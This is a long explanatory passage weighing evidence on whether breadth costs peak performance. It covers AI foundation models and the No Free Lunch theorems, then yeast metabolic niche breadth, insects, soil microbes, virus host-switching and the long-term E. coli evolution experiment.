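# Generalist and specialist performance in AI models, living species, firms and chips

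## What it means for breadth to cost peak performance

A generalist is an organism, AI model, firm or chip that handles many kinds of task or environment. A specialist handles only a few, because evolution, training or design has fitted it to them. Many people believe that generalists do each job worse than a specialist would. This belief is about peak performance, meaning how well a system does on one task rather than on average over many. A family doctor may do more good than a heart surgeon over a year of ordinary patients, but the surgeon is better at heart surgery. There is a tradeoff between two tasks when getting better at one makes a system worse at the other.

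In AI, the question is mostly about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses broad data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word across a large sample of the web. Finetuning is further training on data for a particular task. Both stages use compute, which is measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model.

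Hospitals, banks and law firms are specialists. If breadth always lowers peak performance, a single AI that tried to do all their work should lose in each field to the specialist institution or to a narrower AI system. If breadth lowers it only slightly, one system could in principle outcompete many specialised institutions at once.

### The argument for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 position paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, is the fullest recent statement of the belief. They argue against the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as an AI that can do everything a human can. They would rather pursue AI that adapts quickly to whichever tasks matter, partly because they think generality is a losing strategy.

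They argue that, because resources are finite, a system that spends its energy on a limited set of tasks will beat one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since each task's share shrinks towards zero. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no single algorithm works best on every problem, and negative transfer, where training on one task harms performance on another because both compete for the same parameters or pull them in different directions. From ecology they take the idea that an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. They also argue that market competition removes whatever falls below the performance threshold, so AI models that are too costly or too inaccurate in the domains that matter will lose out to better-matched ones.

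Their example is an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry. (For a computer, folding a protein means predicting the molecule's three-dimensional shape.) They expect such a system to fold proteins worse than one that does only that.

The argument from markets can't show on its own that breadth lowers peak performance, because competition favours whatever performs better, and that is the specialist only if breadth already lowers performance. The argument from finite energy is correct for infinitely many tasks, but nobody needs infinitely many, and it assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with any other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. How often that happens, and how much it helps, has to be measured.

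They also make a large concession when they write that the two-way folder will fall short "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance through routing, in which a model sends each query to a different subset of its parameters. This has some merit as a description of how AI systems develop. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language-based models can replace specialised architectures and concluded that specialisation tends to move elsewhere in the system rather than vanish. Researchers working on protein-language models, for example, found that sequences alone were not enough and added a separate channel for structure. But a system with specialised parts is still one system that handles many tasks, so the concession gives up most of what was in dispute about whether a single AI could outperform many specialists.

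Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to an earlier version of the argument. In December 2025 LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. In a reply on X, quoted at length in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis treats generality as a property of the architecture, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and foundation models both come close to this. He granted that any finite system needs some specialisation around whatever it is learning.

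Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, with finite memory, time and attention, people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". That is surely true, but it is compatible with nearly everything Hassabis said, since the sliver could contain every job anyone has ever paid for. Both sides agree that finite systems must specialise to some degree, but they disagree about whether to call the result general. Neither quantifies how much peak performance a system loses by taking on one more useful task.

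### The No Free Lunch theorem

People often take the mathematical part of the case to settle the matter. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, summarises results he first published in the 1990s. He showed that if every possible problem is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average. For learning algorithms, this result covers only predictions about cases outside the training data.

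For example, if three inputs are each labeled yes or no, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and has to guess the label of input 3. One rule is to repeat the label of input 2, and a contrary rule is to guess the opposite of that label.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 (hidden) | Repeating rule | Contrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
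| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right for four of the eight labellings, and no other rule would do better. Whichever two labels the learner sees, exactly two labellings fit them. Those two differ only on input 3, so any guess about it is right for one and wrong for the other.

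If labels along the row change at most once, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no never occur, and six labellings remain. If those six are equally likely, the repeating rule is right in four of them and the contrary rule in two. This mild regularity makes the repeating rule right twice as often as the contrary rule in every subject where it holds, whether the labels record rainfall or disease.

Wolpert does not advocate the uniform distribution and treats it as a tool for proving other things. But he warns that knowing the real world is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm. In the example, if the world had instead ruled out yes-yes-yes and no-no-no, the contrary rule would have won by the same four to two. In his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on.

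Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go further and argue that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since under it past examples give no information about the next one, however many there are. They keep the weaker claim that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is a real limit on universal learners, but it doesn't show whether such situations matter in practice.

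The version of the no-free-lunch theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite concerns optimisation, the search for the best value of some function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which input gets which value, for any problem in the set, always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps, for example, would produce noise unlike any terrain a surveyor will face. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

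Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used compression to measure how much structure real datasets have. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost every dataset drawn uniformly at random is incompressible, but real ones compress well. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned the regularities, though the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues infer that real datasets share a good deal of structure, which a single learner with a preference for simple answers can exploit across many fields.

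Wolpert regards arguments from complexity as one more assumption about which problems are likely, and in a strict sense he is right. But a well-supported assumption is enough for this question, because no one is asking for an AI that can handle random noise in addition to real tasks such as protein folding and laundry.

The theorem is also narrower than the debate, because it compares learning algorithms. A protein specialist and a generalist may well use the same algorithm and differ only in their training data, and the theorem does not imply that adding data about laundry makes the protein predictions worse.

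### Systems below the Pareto front

Whether adding skills must hurt performance depends on how close a system is to the limit of what is possible. Suppose a laboratory scores every model it could build on a given budget in chemistry and in law. The models that no other model beats in both subjects form the Pareto front. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* defines the front in the same way for living things, as the designs that remain once every dominated one is removed.

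Suppose one possible model scores 75 in chemistry and 70 in law, another scores 85 and 60, and both lie on the front. Moving from one to the other raises one score and lowers the other. A laboratory whose current model scores 60 and 55 does not face this tradeoff, because better data or a better training method could raise both scores. It could go on improving its model at everything for years without meeting a tradeoff. A larger budget also allows both scores to rise, because it moves the front itself outwards.

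So all-round improvement does not rule out tradeoffs, since the system may only have had room to improve. Nor does a gain in one trait and a loss in another prove that a system has reached the front, where improving one trait must worsen another. In *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, the first mutations improved both fermentation and respiration, while later ones tended to improve respiration alone, often making fermentation worse. The experimenters concluded that physiological limits did not explain the change.

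Whether a generalist outperforms a mixture of specialists depends on the shape of the front. Suppose two specialists each score 10 on their own task and 0 on the other's, so an even mixture of them averages 5 on each. A generalist that scores 7 on both beats the mixture, although it loses to each specialist on that specialist's own task. A generalist that scores 3 on both does worse than the mixture. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* makes this point about bacteria: a single generalist type does best overall where the front bulges outwards, and a population does better as a mix of specialists where it curves inwards.

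The tradeoff disappears in the limiting case of a perfect generalist. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a generalist with zero excess loss matches every specialist on each of its tasks. Excess loss is the amount by which a model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. It can't be negative, so if it averages zero over all the tasks, it must be zero on each. Real models don't reach zero, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not what happens at a given size. Goldfeder and colleagues word their prediction about this inconsistently. In one place they expect that the two-way folder will not match the protein specialist, and in another that it is unlikely to exceed it. A perfect generalist would match the specialist without exceeding it, so it would contradict only the first version.

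### Four comparisons

"The generalist won" can mean several things. Rezaee separates eight senses in which a general model might replace a specialised one, and notes that equal accuracy does not imply equal cost. Four comparisons matter most for judging whether breadth lowers peak performance, and a system can win one and lose another.

An equal-budget comparison gives the generalist and the specialist the same data, size or compute. It tests the argument from finite resources directly, because it isolates the effect of dividing a fixed amount of effort. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) describes one such comparison, in which researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The specialised versions made seven passes through a small, filtered dataset, the general versions made one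 pass through a large one, and both used the same compute.

Unequal budgets can hide a tradeoff. If one laboratory splits 10 units of compute evenly between chemistry and law, while another has only 2 units and puts both into chemistry, the generalist gets more chemistry training than the specialist. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* describes a biological model of this by van Noordwijk and de Jong, in which a tradeoff between two traits shows up only when individuals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have to divide.

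A best-available comparison sets the strongest existing generalist against the strongest existing specialist, whatever each cost. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports one example, a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. This result can't rule out that breadth lowers peak performance, since the general models may have had far larger budgets. But it is what a hospital choosing a tool wants to know, and it is closer to the question of whether generalists or specialists win when they compete.

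The case for specialists is clearer when models take the same compute to run. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, start from the observation that a small model can't fit a broad training set as well as a large one, so a user with only enough compute to run a small model has to give up generality to get good results in one domain. Their large model had 771 million parameters against 126 million for the small ones, and took about four times as long to run. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that a small vision model, pretrained on data from the place where it would operate, outperformed general models that took four times as much compute to run. But each new place needs its own pretraining, so the specialist saves compute overall only after enough use. Rezaee cites a starker case, in which Tan and colleagues removed the language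 model from three forecasting systems. The simplified systems did as well or better in most comparisons, with up to a thousand times less training and running time.

The remaining comparison is between a specialist and a generalist that has been finetuned on the task. The result depends partly on when the specialised data is introduced. The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, mixed small collections of text on chemistry, music and mathematical proof into pretraining from the start, instead of saving them for finetuning. In domains far from ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat a conventionally pretrained one with 3 billion. The early mixing also reduced how much general knowledge the models lost during finetuning, so the result is not simply a win for specialists.

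## Yeast species that use many foods and still grow fast

Ecologists call the range of foods, hosts or conditions that an organism can use its niche breadth. If breadth always lowers peak performance, a species with a broad niche should do worse on each food than a species that specialises in it. *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nearly every known species of Saccharomycotina, a group that includes baker's yeast and the human pathogen *Candida albicans*. The group is more than 400 million years old, and its species differ genetically about as much as animals or plants do, so evolution has had a long time to bring them close to any limits that exist.

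The researchers assembled 1,154 genomes from 1,051 species and measured growth in 853 of the strains. They offered each strain 18 carbon sources, one at a time, most of them sugars such as glucose, lactose and xylose. They recorded how cloudy each culture was every two hours for a week and used these readings to calculate a growth rate. They also tested six nitrogen sources.

The researchers made 1,000 shuffled versions of the table showing which carbon sources each strain grew on. They classed a strain as a generalist if it used significantly more carbon sources than expected from the shuffled tables, and as a specialist if it used significantly fewer. The 95 generalists used a median of 12 carbon sources, the 110 specialists used a median of 4, and the other 648 strains, which the researchers called standard, used a median of 8.

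### Who grows fastest

For each food, the researchers called the top quarter of growth rates fast and the bottom quarter slow. If breadth were unrelated to speed, about 25% of any group's rates would be fast and 25% slow. Less than 25% of the specialists' rates were fast, whereas the share should have been above 25% if being able to use many foods slowed growth.

| Growth rates compared | Specialists | Generalists |
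|---|---|---|
| All foods: fast | 15% | 33% |
| All foods: slow | 38% | 20% |
| Each strain's best food: fast | 9% | 43% |
| Each strain's best food: slow | 42% | 14% |

A specialist may be excellent at one food and mediocre at the other three it can use, so the lower half of the table counts only each strain's best food. This made the specialists look worse. The comparison favours generalists a little, because the best of 12 rates tends to be higher than the best of 4. Opulente and colleagues also ran a comparison that favours specialists, in which they matched each specialist on its best food against every standard and generalist strain that could grow on that food, whether or not it was that strain's best. The results were similar.

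The paper also reports that no specialist was the fastest grower on any of the 18 foods. This is fairly weak evidence, because specialists contributed only 381 of the roughly 6,800 growth rates (853 strains using eight foods on average), or about one in eighteen. By chance alone, they would be fastest on about one of the 18 foods, and they would be fastest on none about a third of the time. The percentages in the table are much better evidence.

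Those percentages could also mislead because the strains are related. The order that contains baker's yeast has 33 specialists and 3 generalists among its 82 tested strains, while the order that contains *Candida albicans* has 9 specialists and 53 generalists among 347. Suppose the ancestor of the first order lost several abilities and, for some unrelated reason, also grew slowly. Its descendants would inherit both traits, and counting each strain as independent evidence would count the same coincidence dozens of times.

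The standard remedy is a regression that uses the species' family tree. It fits a line relating breadth to growth rate on the assumption that close relatives depart from the line in similar ways, so a cluster of sister species counts for less than the same number of distant ones. With this correction, yeasts with broader diets still grew significantly faster on five foods: glucose, mannose, galactose, fructose and myo-inositol. On the other 13, breadth and growth rate were not significantly related.

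The effect was also small. Each extra food was associated with an increase of 0.001 to 0.002 in growth rate, so a yeast that uses 12 foods would be expected to grow at most about 0.016 faster than one that uses 4. Two related species, *Candida parapsilosis* and *Candida tropicalis*, had growth rates on glucose of 0.042 and 0.124, a gap five times as large. The corrected data show no detectable penalty for breadth on any food, which is enough to contradict the prediction, but they don't show that breadth makes a yeast grow much faster.

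The study also found no trade-off between using many carbon sources and using many nitrogen sources. Only one carbon generalist was a nitrogen specialist, and only two carbon specialists were nitrogen generalists, far fewer than expected by chance. Chris Todd Hittinger, one of the study's leaders, says in GLBRC's *These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too*, "I wouldn't have predicted that relationship at all."

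### Specialists that arise by losing genes

Opulente and colleagues think many specialists are yeasts that lost abilities their ancestors had, which could explain why specialists are common even if they gain no speed. When a yeast lives for many generations without lactose, mutations that break its genes for digesting lactose do no harm, so they can spread by chance. The yeast ends up with a narrower diet and is no better at eating the foods that remain. If there were a tradeoff, losing the ability to eat one food should make the yeast better at eating another.

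The researchers used the family tree to estimate how often yeasts had gained and lost the ability to use each of the eight foods that fewer than three quarters of generalists could use. Across the whole tree, yeasts lost these abilities more readily than they gained them, but there was some evidence of gains in generalist lineages. Generalists seem to have kept abilities that most of their relatives lost, and sometimes to have gained new ones.

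The genomes fit this account. After correction for ancestry, yeasts had about 36 more genes for each additional carbon source they could use. A yeast that uses 12 carbon sources would therefore have about 288 more genes than one that uses 4, a difference of around 5% of the average yeast's 5,908 genes. Some of the extra genes have no direct role in carbon metabolism. *Chemosynthesis enables microbial communities to flourish in a marine cave ecosystem* found a similar pattern in cave microbes. Those living throughout the caves had about 4,700 genes on average, compared with 3,900 for those confined to one part, though both groups varied widely.

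Some of the genes that distinguish generalist yeasts from specialists each help with many foods. A machine-learning classifier given only a list of each yeast's genes correctly identified 88% of specialists and 89% of generalists. The gene most useful to the classifier encodes part of complex I, a large assembly of proteins that helps the cell extract energy from food. It was present in 95% of generalists and 29% of specialists. Baker's yeast uses single-protein substitutes for complex I, which capture less energy for the cell.

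Two whole orders rich in specialists have lost the standard complex I, so a classifier like this could succeed just by identifying which group a yeast belongs to. But the same contrast appeared within another order, the Pichiales, where all 5 generalists had the complex I gene and only 6 of 33 specialists did. Generalists and specialists also differed in their ability to make carnitine, a molecule that helps carry fuel into the cell's mitochondria when glucose is unavailable. Judging by their genes, 91% of generalists could make it, compared with 20% of specialists.

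This weakens the argument from finite resources, because a generalist yeast puts some of its resources into machinery that it uses on most of its foods. A specialist that has lost this machinery has fewer genes to maintain, but it may also get less energy from the foods it still eats.

### Costs that a growth test can miss

The yeasts grew in the laboratory with plenty of one food, no competitors and a fixed temperature. Such conditions are rare in nature, and Opulente and colleagues accept that tradeoffs probably do exist there. Their example is the genus *Hanseniaspora*, which has lost many genes, including some for repairing DNA. Ten of the 14 *Hanseniaspora* yeasts they tested were specialists. Yet on grapes at harvest and in the first stages of fermentation, *Hanseniaspora* species outgrow other yeasts, including baker's yeast, although laboratory growth rates alone would suggest the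 opposite.

The choice of foods could also mislead, because a yeast that specialises in a food outside the 18 tested would seem to grow poorly on everything. And 65% of strains grew fastest on glucose, so specialists and generalists often had the same "best food". The study is therefore better evidence about yeasts that use few foods than about yeasts finely adapted to an unusual one.

Growth rate is only one part of fitness, because a microbe also has to survive when the food runs out. If fast growers die sooner then, the fastest strain in a week-long test could lose over a year. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* models this with three types of microbe and two nutrients that arrive at random. In the model, getting better at one nutrient always made a microbe worse at the other. With the strength of that trade-off held fixed, either generalists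 or specialists could come to dominate, depending on how fast the microbes grew on average and how strongly fast growth raised the death rate in famine. So a test of growth alone may not predict which strategy wins.

The evidence about habitats is even weaker. The researchers had only one recorded place of origin for each strain, and a strain may spend most of its life somewhere else. The broad habitat categories also held similar mixtures. Strains from plants included 25 generalists and 31 specialists, and strains from insects and their relatives included 24 generalists and 16 specialists. One generalist and one specialist even came from the tunnels of the same species of beetle in the same species of tree. The study doesn't support GLBRC's claim that the data showed environment plays only a limited role. The researchers write that they had too few specialists and generalists in each habitat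 to test rigorously for environmental causes.

### A Pareto front among yeast mutants

An experiment at Stanford University, published in 2019, did find tradeoffs in baker's yeast. When this yeast grows on glucose, it first ferments the sugar into ethanol, then respires the ethanol, and finally stops growing. The biologists moved samples to fresh glucose every day, every two days, every five days, or at alternating intervals of one and five days. Each schedule favored yeast that did well in a different mix of the three phases. The biologists then isolated about 500 mutants that were fitter than the ancestor, most with a single helpful mutation.

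A few of these mutants improved modestly in all three phases, so the ancestor was not yet at the Pareto front. But no mutant combined the best fermentation with the best respiration, or the best respiration with the best survival in the waiting phase. Mutants with a broken copy of the gene SXM1, for example, gained more than 6% in fitness per hour of fermentation and lost 2 to 3% per hour of respiration. The biologists calculated that they had an 84 to 99% chance of seeing a single-letter DNA change that maximised both fermentation and respiration, if one existed. They also estimated that finding the fronts took 100 to 300 independent mutants, so a smaller experiment could easily have missed the tradeoffs.

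This is compatible with the survey of species, because the experiment measured phases of growth on one food, while the survey counted the foods each species could use. A yeast could be unable to maximise both fermentation and respiration, yet still gain the ability to eat xylose without growing more slowly.

The two studies also cover very different lengths of time. The Stanford front marks what one mutation could reach in about 80 generations, while yeast species differ by hundreds of genes. Combinations of mutations might get past the front, though the experiment's three double mutants came no closer to it than single mutants did.

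Finally, a comparison between species can hide a tradeoff within each species, as differences in total resources do in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model. A yeast with complex I may have more energy for everything it does. It could face the same tradeoffs as yeasts without complex I and still grow faster on every food. So the survey shows that tradeoffs don't decide which species grow fastest, but not that yeasts are free of them.

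### Evidence from insects, soil and other fungi

Ecologists doubted the tradeoff long before the yeast survey. Much of their evidence comes from insects that eat plants. The usual test is to raise siblings on different plants. If adaptation to one plant harms performance on another, families that do well on the first should do badly on the second. In an influential 1988 review, Futuyma and Moreno suggested that such genetic tradeoffs might not be common. Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*, concluded that later work supported this. The correlations were nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero, meaning that some families were more vigorous than others.

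Goldfeder and colleagues borrow the ecological idea that a generalist is never ideal for any one environment. The 2012 review describes this idea as an assumption of older genetic models and calls the evidence for it poor. It also cautions that many of the experiments used weak designs, that most looked only at young insects, and that a handful of genes with real tradeoffs could prevent a perfect generalist while being very hard to detect.

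Forister and colleagues also explain how specialists can evolve without a tradeoff. If an insect's performance on two plants is positively but imperfectly correlated, selection will improve performance most on the plant the insect uses more often, which then favours insects that prefer that plant. Gene loss can also contribute. The fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia*, which specialises in one host, has lost genes for tasting bitter compounds, some of which may have kept its ancestors away from that host.

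The review does report that specialists have one advantage, in decision-making. Specialist insects choose better places to lay eggs and decide faster whether to accept a plant. One explanation is that a small nervous system can process only a limited number of cues. A growth test on yeast could not detect this disadvantage of breadth, because the researchers gave the yeast their food directly.

Recent work on other microbes is mixed. The University of Maryland's *The Broader a Fungus's Diet, the Better It Kills Insects* (2026) describes a study of eight strains of *Metarhizium robertsii*, a fungus that kills insects and also lives on plant roots. Strains that could grow on more of 95 nutrients were better at both killing insects and living on roots. Raymond St. Leger, the senior author, had expected a tradeoff between the two. But the broad strains were not better at everything, because the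 slower killers produced huge numbers of spores, which survive until another insect comes along. The eight strains also fell into only two groups, one older and one more recent, so the whole pattern could reflect a single evolutionary change.

The clearest recent evidence that generalists grow more slowly comes from soil. *Specialist–Generalist Trade-Offs in Microbial Growth Rates Across Soil Habitats*, a 2025 preprint, measured growth in the soil itself by supplying water with a heavy form of oxygen, which microbes build into their DNA as they multiply. It compared soil around living roots, soil around decaying roots, and soil with both. Bacteria that grew in only one of these habitats grew faster than bacteria that grew in several. Fungi showed little difference, which is closer to the yeast result.

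Even among bacteria, the fastest growers may not be the most abundant. Utrecht University's *Even in their own environment, specialist microbes are dominated by generalists* reports that generalists dominate specialists, the reverse of the soil study's ranking, in a large global dataset that used DNA to identify the microbes in each sample. It measured which microbes were abundant, whereas the soil study measured which were multiplying. A bacterium that multiplies quickly can still be rare if it also dies quickly or if the conditions that suit it seldom last.

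## Populations evolved in constant and in changing environments

Surveys of living species show the results of evolution but rarely the process. In a laboratory, biologists can divide one ancestral population into many, keep some in a constant environment, move others back and forth between two environments, and compare the specialists and generalists that result. Microbes suit this work because they go through hundreds of generations in a few months, and samples of the ancestor can be frozen for later comparison.

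### When selection favours a generalist

In *The problem of mediocre generalists*, Visher and Boots (2020) trace the theory to a 1968 book by the ecologist Richard Levins, who asked why not every species is a generalist when conditions vary almost everywhere. Levins assumed a tradeoff between environments and showed that whether generalists or specialists win depends on the shape of the tradeoff curve and on how the environment varies. Variation is fine-grained if each individual meets both environments during its life, like a bird that eats both seeds and insects. It is coarse-grained if an individual spends its whole life in one environment but its offspring may live in the other, like an insect that has to eat whatever crop the farmer planted that year.

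Suppose a specialist does very well in environment A and badly in B, while a generalist is mediocre in both.

| | Fitness in A | Fitness in B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Generalist | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A fitness of 1.0 here means ten surviving offspring. Under fine-grained variation, an individual divides its life evenly between A and B, and its fitness is the average of its two scores. The specialist then does better, with 0.60 to the generalist's 0.55. If the environment instead switches every generation, the scores multiply. The specialist has 10 offspring in A, each of which has 2 in B, which makes 20 grandchildren. The generalist has 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25. Growth over the generations therefore depends on the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores), which is 0.55 for the generalist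 and 0.45 for the specialist. After ten generations, the generalist's descendants outnumber the specialist's by about eight to one.

The opposite specialist scores 0.2 in A and 1.0 in B. A straight line between the two specialists passes through 0.60 in both environments, so a generalist at 0.55 sits slightly inside the line, and the tradeoff curve bends inwards. The grain of the variation affects whether the generalist wins only if it scores between 0.45 and 0.60, since it would win under either kind of variation above that range and lose under both below it.

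An even mixture of the two specialists would average 0.60 in every generation and beat the generalist. This fits Levins's finding that coarse-grained variation over time can favour several specialists at once. But something has to keep the mixture even, because after one generation in A the A-specialists outnumber the B-specialists by five to one. When the environment then switches to B, the population averages only 0.33.

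### Three sources of cost

Levins built the tradeoff into his model without settling where it came from. Biologists have since proposed three mechanisms that could make breadth costly.

Antagonistic pleiotropy occurs when one version of a gene helps an organism in one environment and harms it in another. A thicker cell wall, for example, might protect a microbe from salt but slow its growth in fresh water. Most people have this mechanism in mind when they say that a jack of all trades is master of none.

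Mutation accumulation is the decay of unused abilities. It probably narrowed the diets of many yeasts without making them any better at using the foods they could still eat.

The remaining mechanism is weaker selection, which Kawecki proposed in 1994 and Whitlock in 1996. Suppose a mutation gives a 2% advantage, but only in environment A. Its average advantage is 2% in a specialist population that always lives in A, and 1% in a generalist population that spends half its generations there. Most new mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, and by a standard approximation a slightly helpful one survives with a probability of about twice its average advantage. So the specialist keeps about 4% of such mutations and the generalist about 2%. Harmful mutations that matter only in A are also harder for the generalist to get rid of.

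Whitlock pointed out that a generalist may have a larger population, because it can live in more places. If its population is twice as large, twice as many helpful mutations arise, which offsets each mutation's lower chance of survival, but each one still spreads more slowly. Visher and Boots explain that this slower spread can leave generalists behind when the environment keeps changing, for instance because a host is evolving resistance.

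How long a generalist's disadvantage should last depends on which of these mechanisms causes it. Antagonistic pleiotropy sets a limit that time alone doesn't remove. Weaker selection only slows the generalist's adaptation, so it could eventually catch up with the specialists if the two environments stay the same.

### Viruses that alternate between hosts

Turner and Elena (2000), in *Cost of host radiation in an RNA virus*, let vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, evolve for 100 generations in cultured cells. The virus was already adapted to hamster kidney cells. Some populations stayed on these cells, some moved to human (HeLa) cells, some moved to dog kidney cells, and others switched between the human and dog cells in a regular or random order.

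Every population improved substantially in its own environment. Viruses that evolved on only one of the new hosts tended to do worse on the other, while those that alternated between the two improved on both. All the viruses on new hosts, including the alternating ones, became less competitive on hamster cells. Elena (2018) described the alternating viruses as "no-cost generalists" in the lecture slides *Can we predict the evolutionary success of a viral strain?*, which is right for the two new hosts they lived on.

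Some of the losses may have been artefacts. Virologists measure fitness by mixing an evolved virus with a reference strain and seeing which multiplies faster. They tell the two apart by a mutation that gives resistance to an antibody. In *Evolutionary genomics of host adaptation in vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV)*, Remold, Rambaut and Turner (2008) reported gene sequences showing that some of the evolved populations had partly lost this marker, which would make them look less fit than they were. Turner and Elena had also used different reference strains on different cells. In *Incongruent fitness landscapes, not tradeoffs, dominate the adaptation of vesicular stomatitis virus*, Smith-Tsurkan, Wilke and Novella (2010) repeated the experiment with a stable marker and one reference strain. The table gives the average fitness of four populations per treatment after 25 transfers to fresh cells,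 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no change from the ancestor.

| Evolved on | Fitness on human cells | Fitness on dog cells | Fitness on hamster cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 3.34 | −1.15 | 0.13 |
| Dog cells | 2.53 | 2.97 | 0.78 |
| Hamster cells | 1.97 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Human and dog cells, alternating | 3.09 | 4.15 | 0.74 |

The alternating viruses did about as well on human cells as the human-cell specialists and at least as well on dog cells as the dog-cell specialists, although they had spent only half as long on each. With four populations per treatment, their apparent lead on dog cells could be chance. Two of the four populations that evolved on human cells became clearly less fit on dog cells, and one of those also became less fit on hamster cells. No other population showed a clear loss.

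Most of the specialists' advantage came from improving more in the environment where they evolved than in others. The viruses that evolved on hamster cells got better at infecting dog cells, but the dog-cell specialists improved far more and would have outcompeted them there. A biologist who compared only the evolved viruses with each other could mistake this for a tradeoff, even though neither group had become worse at infecting either type of cell.

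The result may not extend to hosts that differ more. Smith-Tsurkan and colleagues list several viruses, including dengue and Sindbis, in which other researchers found tradeoffs between insect and mammalian cells. *Infection, dissemination, and transmission efficiencies of Zika virus in Aedes aegypti* reports that Zika virus grown only in mosquito cells did better in live mosquitoes than virus that had alternated between mosquito and mammalian cells. Alternating environments also don't always exert equal selection pressure. In *Adaptation to Fluctuating Temperatures in an RNA Virus*, viruses that switched between temperatures evolved much like those kept at the harsher one.

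### Twelve *E. coli* populations on glucose

The longest-running test began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food the ancestor could use. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask. After 20,000 generations, fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski tested the bacteria's other abilities using plates that measure respiration with a dye. Respiration had fallen on many foods, mostly early on, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, and in many populations at once. Some populations had lost part of their DNA repair and become mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times higher. If decay of unused abilities were the cause, the mutators should have lost much more than the others, but they hadn't. Cooper and Lenski therefore favoured antagonistic pleiotropy.

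Leiby and Marx (2014) came to the opposite conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. When they repeated the dye test, it wrongly showed the bacteria getting worse on glucose itself. So they measured growth directly, mostly on foods where the dye test had shown losses. Each number below is a count of strain-food pairs.

| Strains | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor |
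|---|---|---|
| All, after 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All, after 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate, after 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, after 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined. The losses came later and mostly in the mutators, as expected if unused genes were decaying. Leiby and Marx found further evidence of decay by cooling the cultures from 37°C to 30°C. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions help such proteins hold together. At 30°C, the mutators regained 35 of 61 lost abilities.

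Antagonistic pleiotropy still played some part. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and many got worse at using maltose. But these were exceptions, and the study is strong evidence that a bacterium can get much better at using one food without getting worse at using others.

*The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary published the same day, suggests why so many abilities survived. A cell that eats only glucose still has to build all its parts, and some of the reactions it uses for this also help it digest other foods. The flasks were also not completely uniform, because *E. coli* excretes acetate as it eats glucose. Acetate was the other food on which the populations improved most consistently.

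### Generalists that fall behind later

The *E. coli* experiment shows what specialists lose, but the argument against generalists is about how they compare with specialists on the specialist's own task. Satterwhite and Cooper made this comparison in *E. coli* in 2015 and, according to Visher and Boots, found that generalists adapted to several foods as fast as specialists at first but lagged behind over longer periods.

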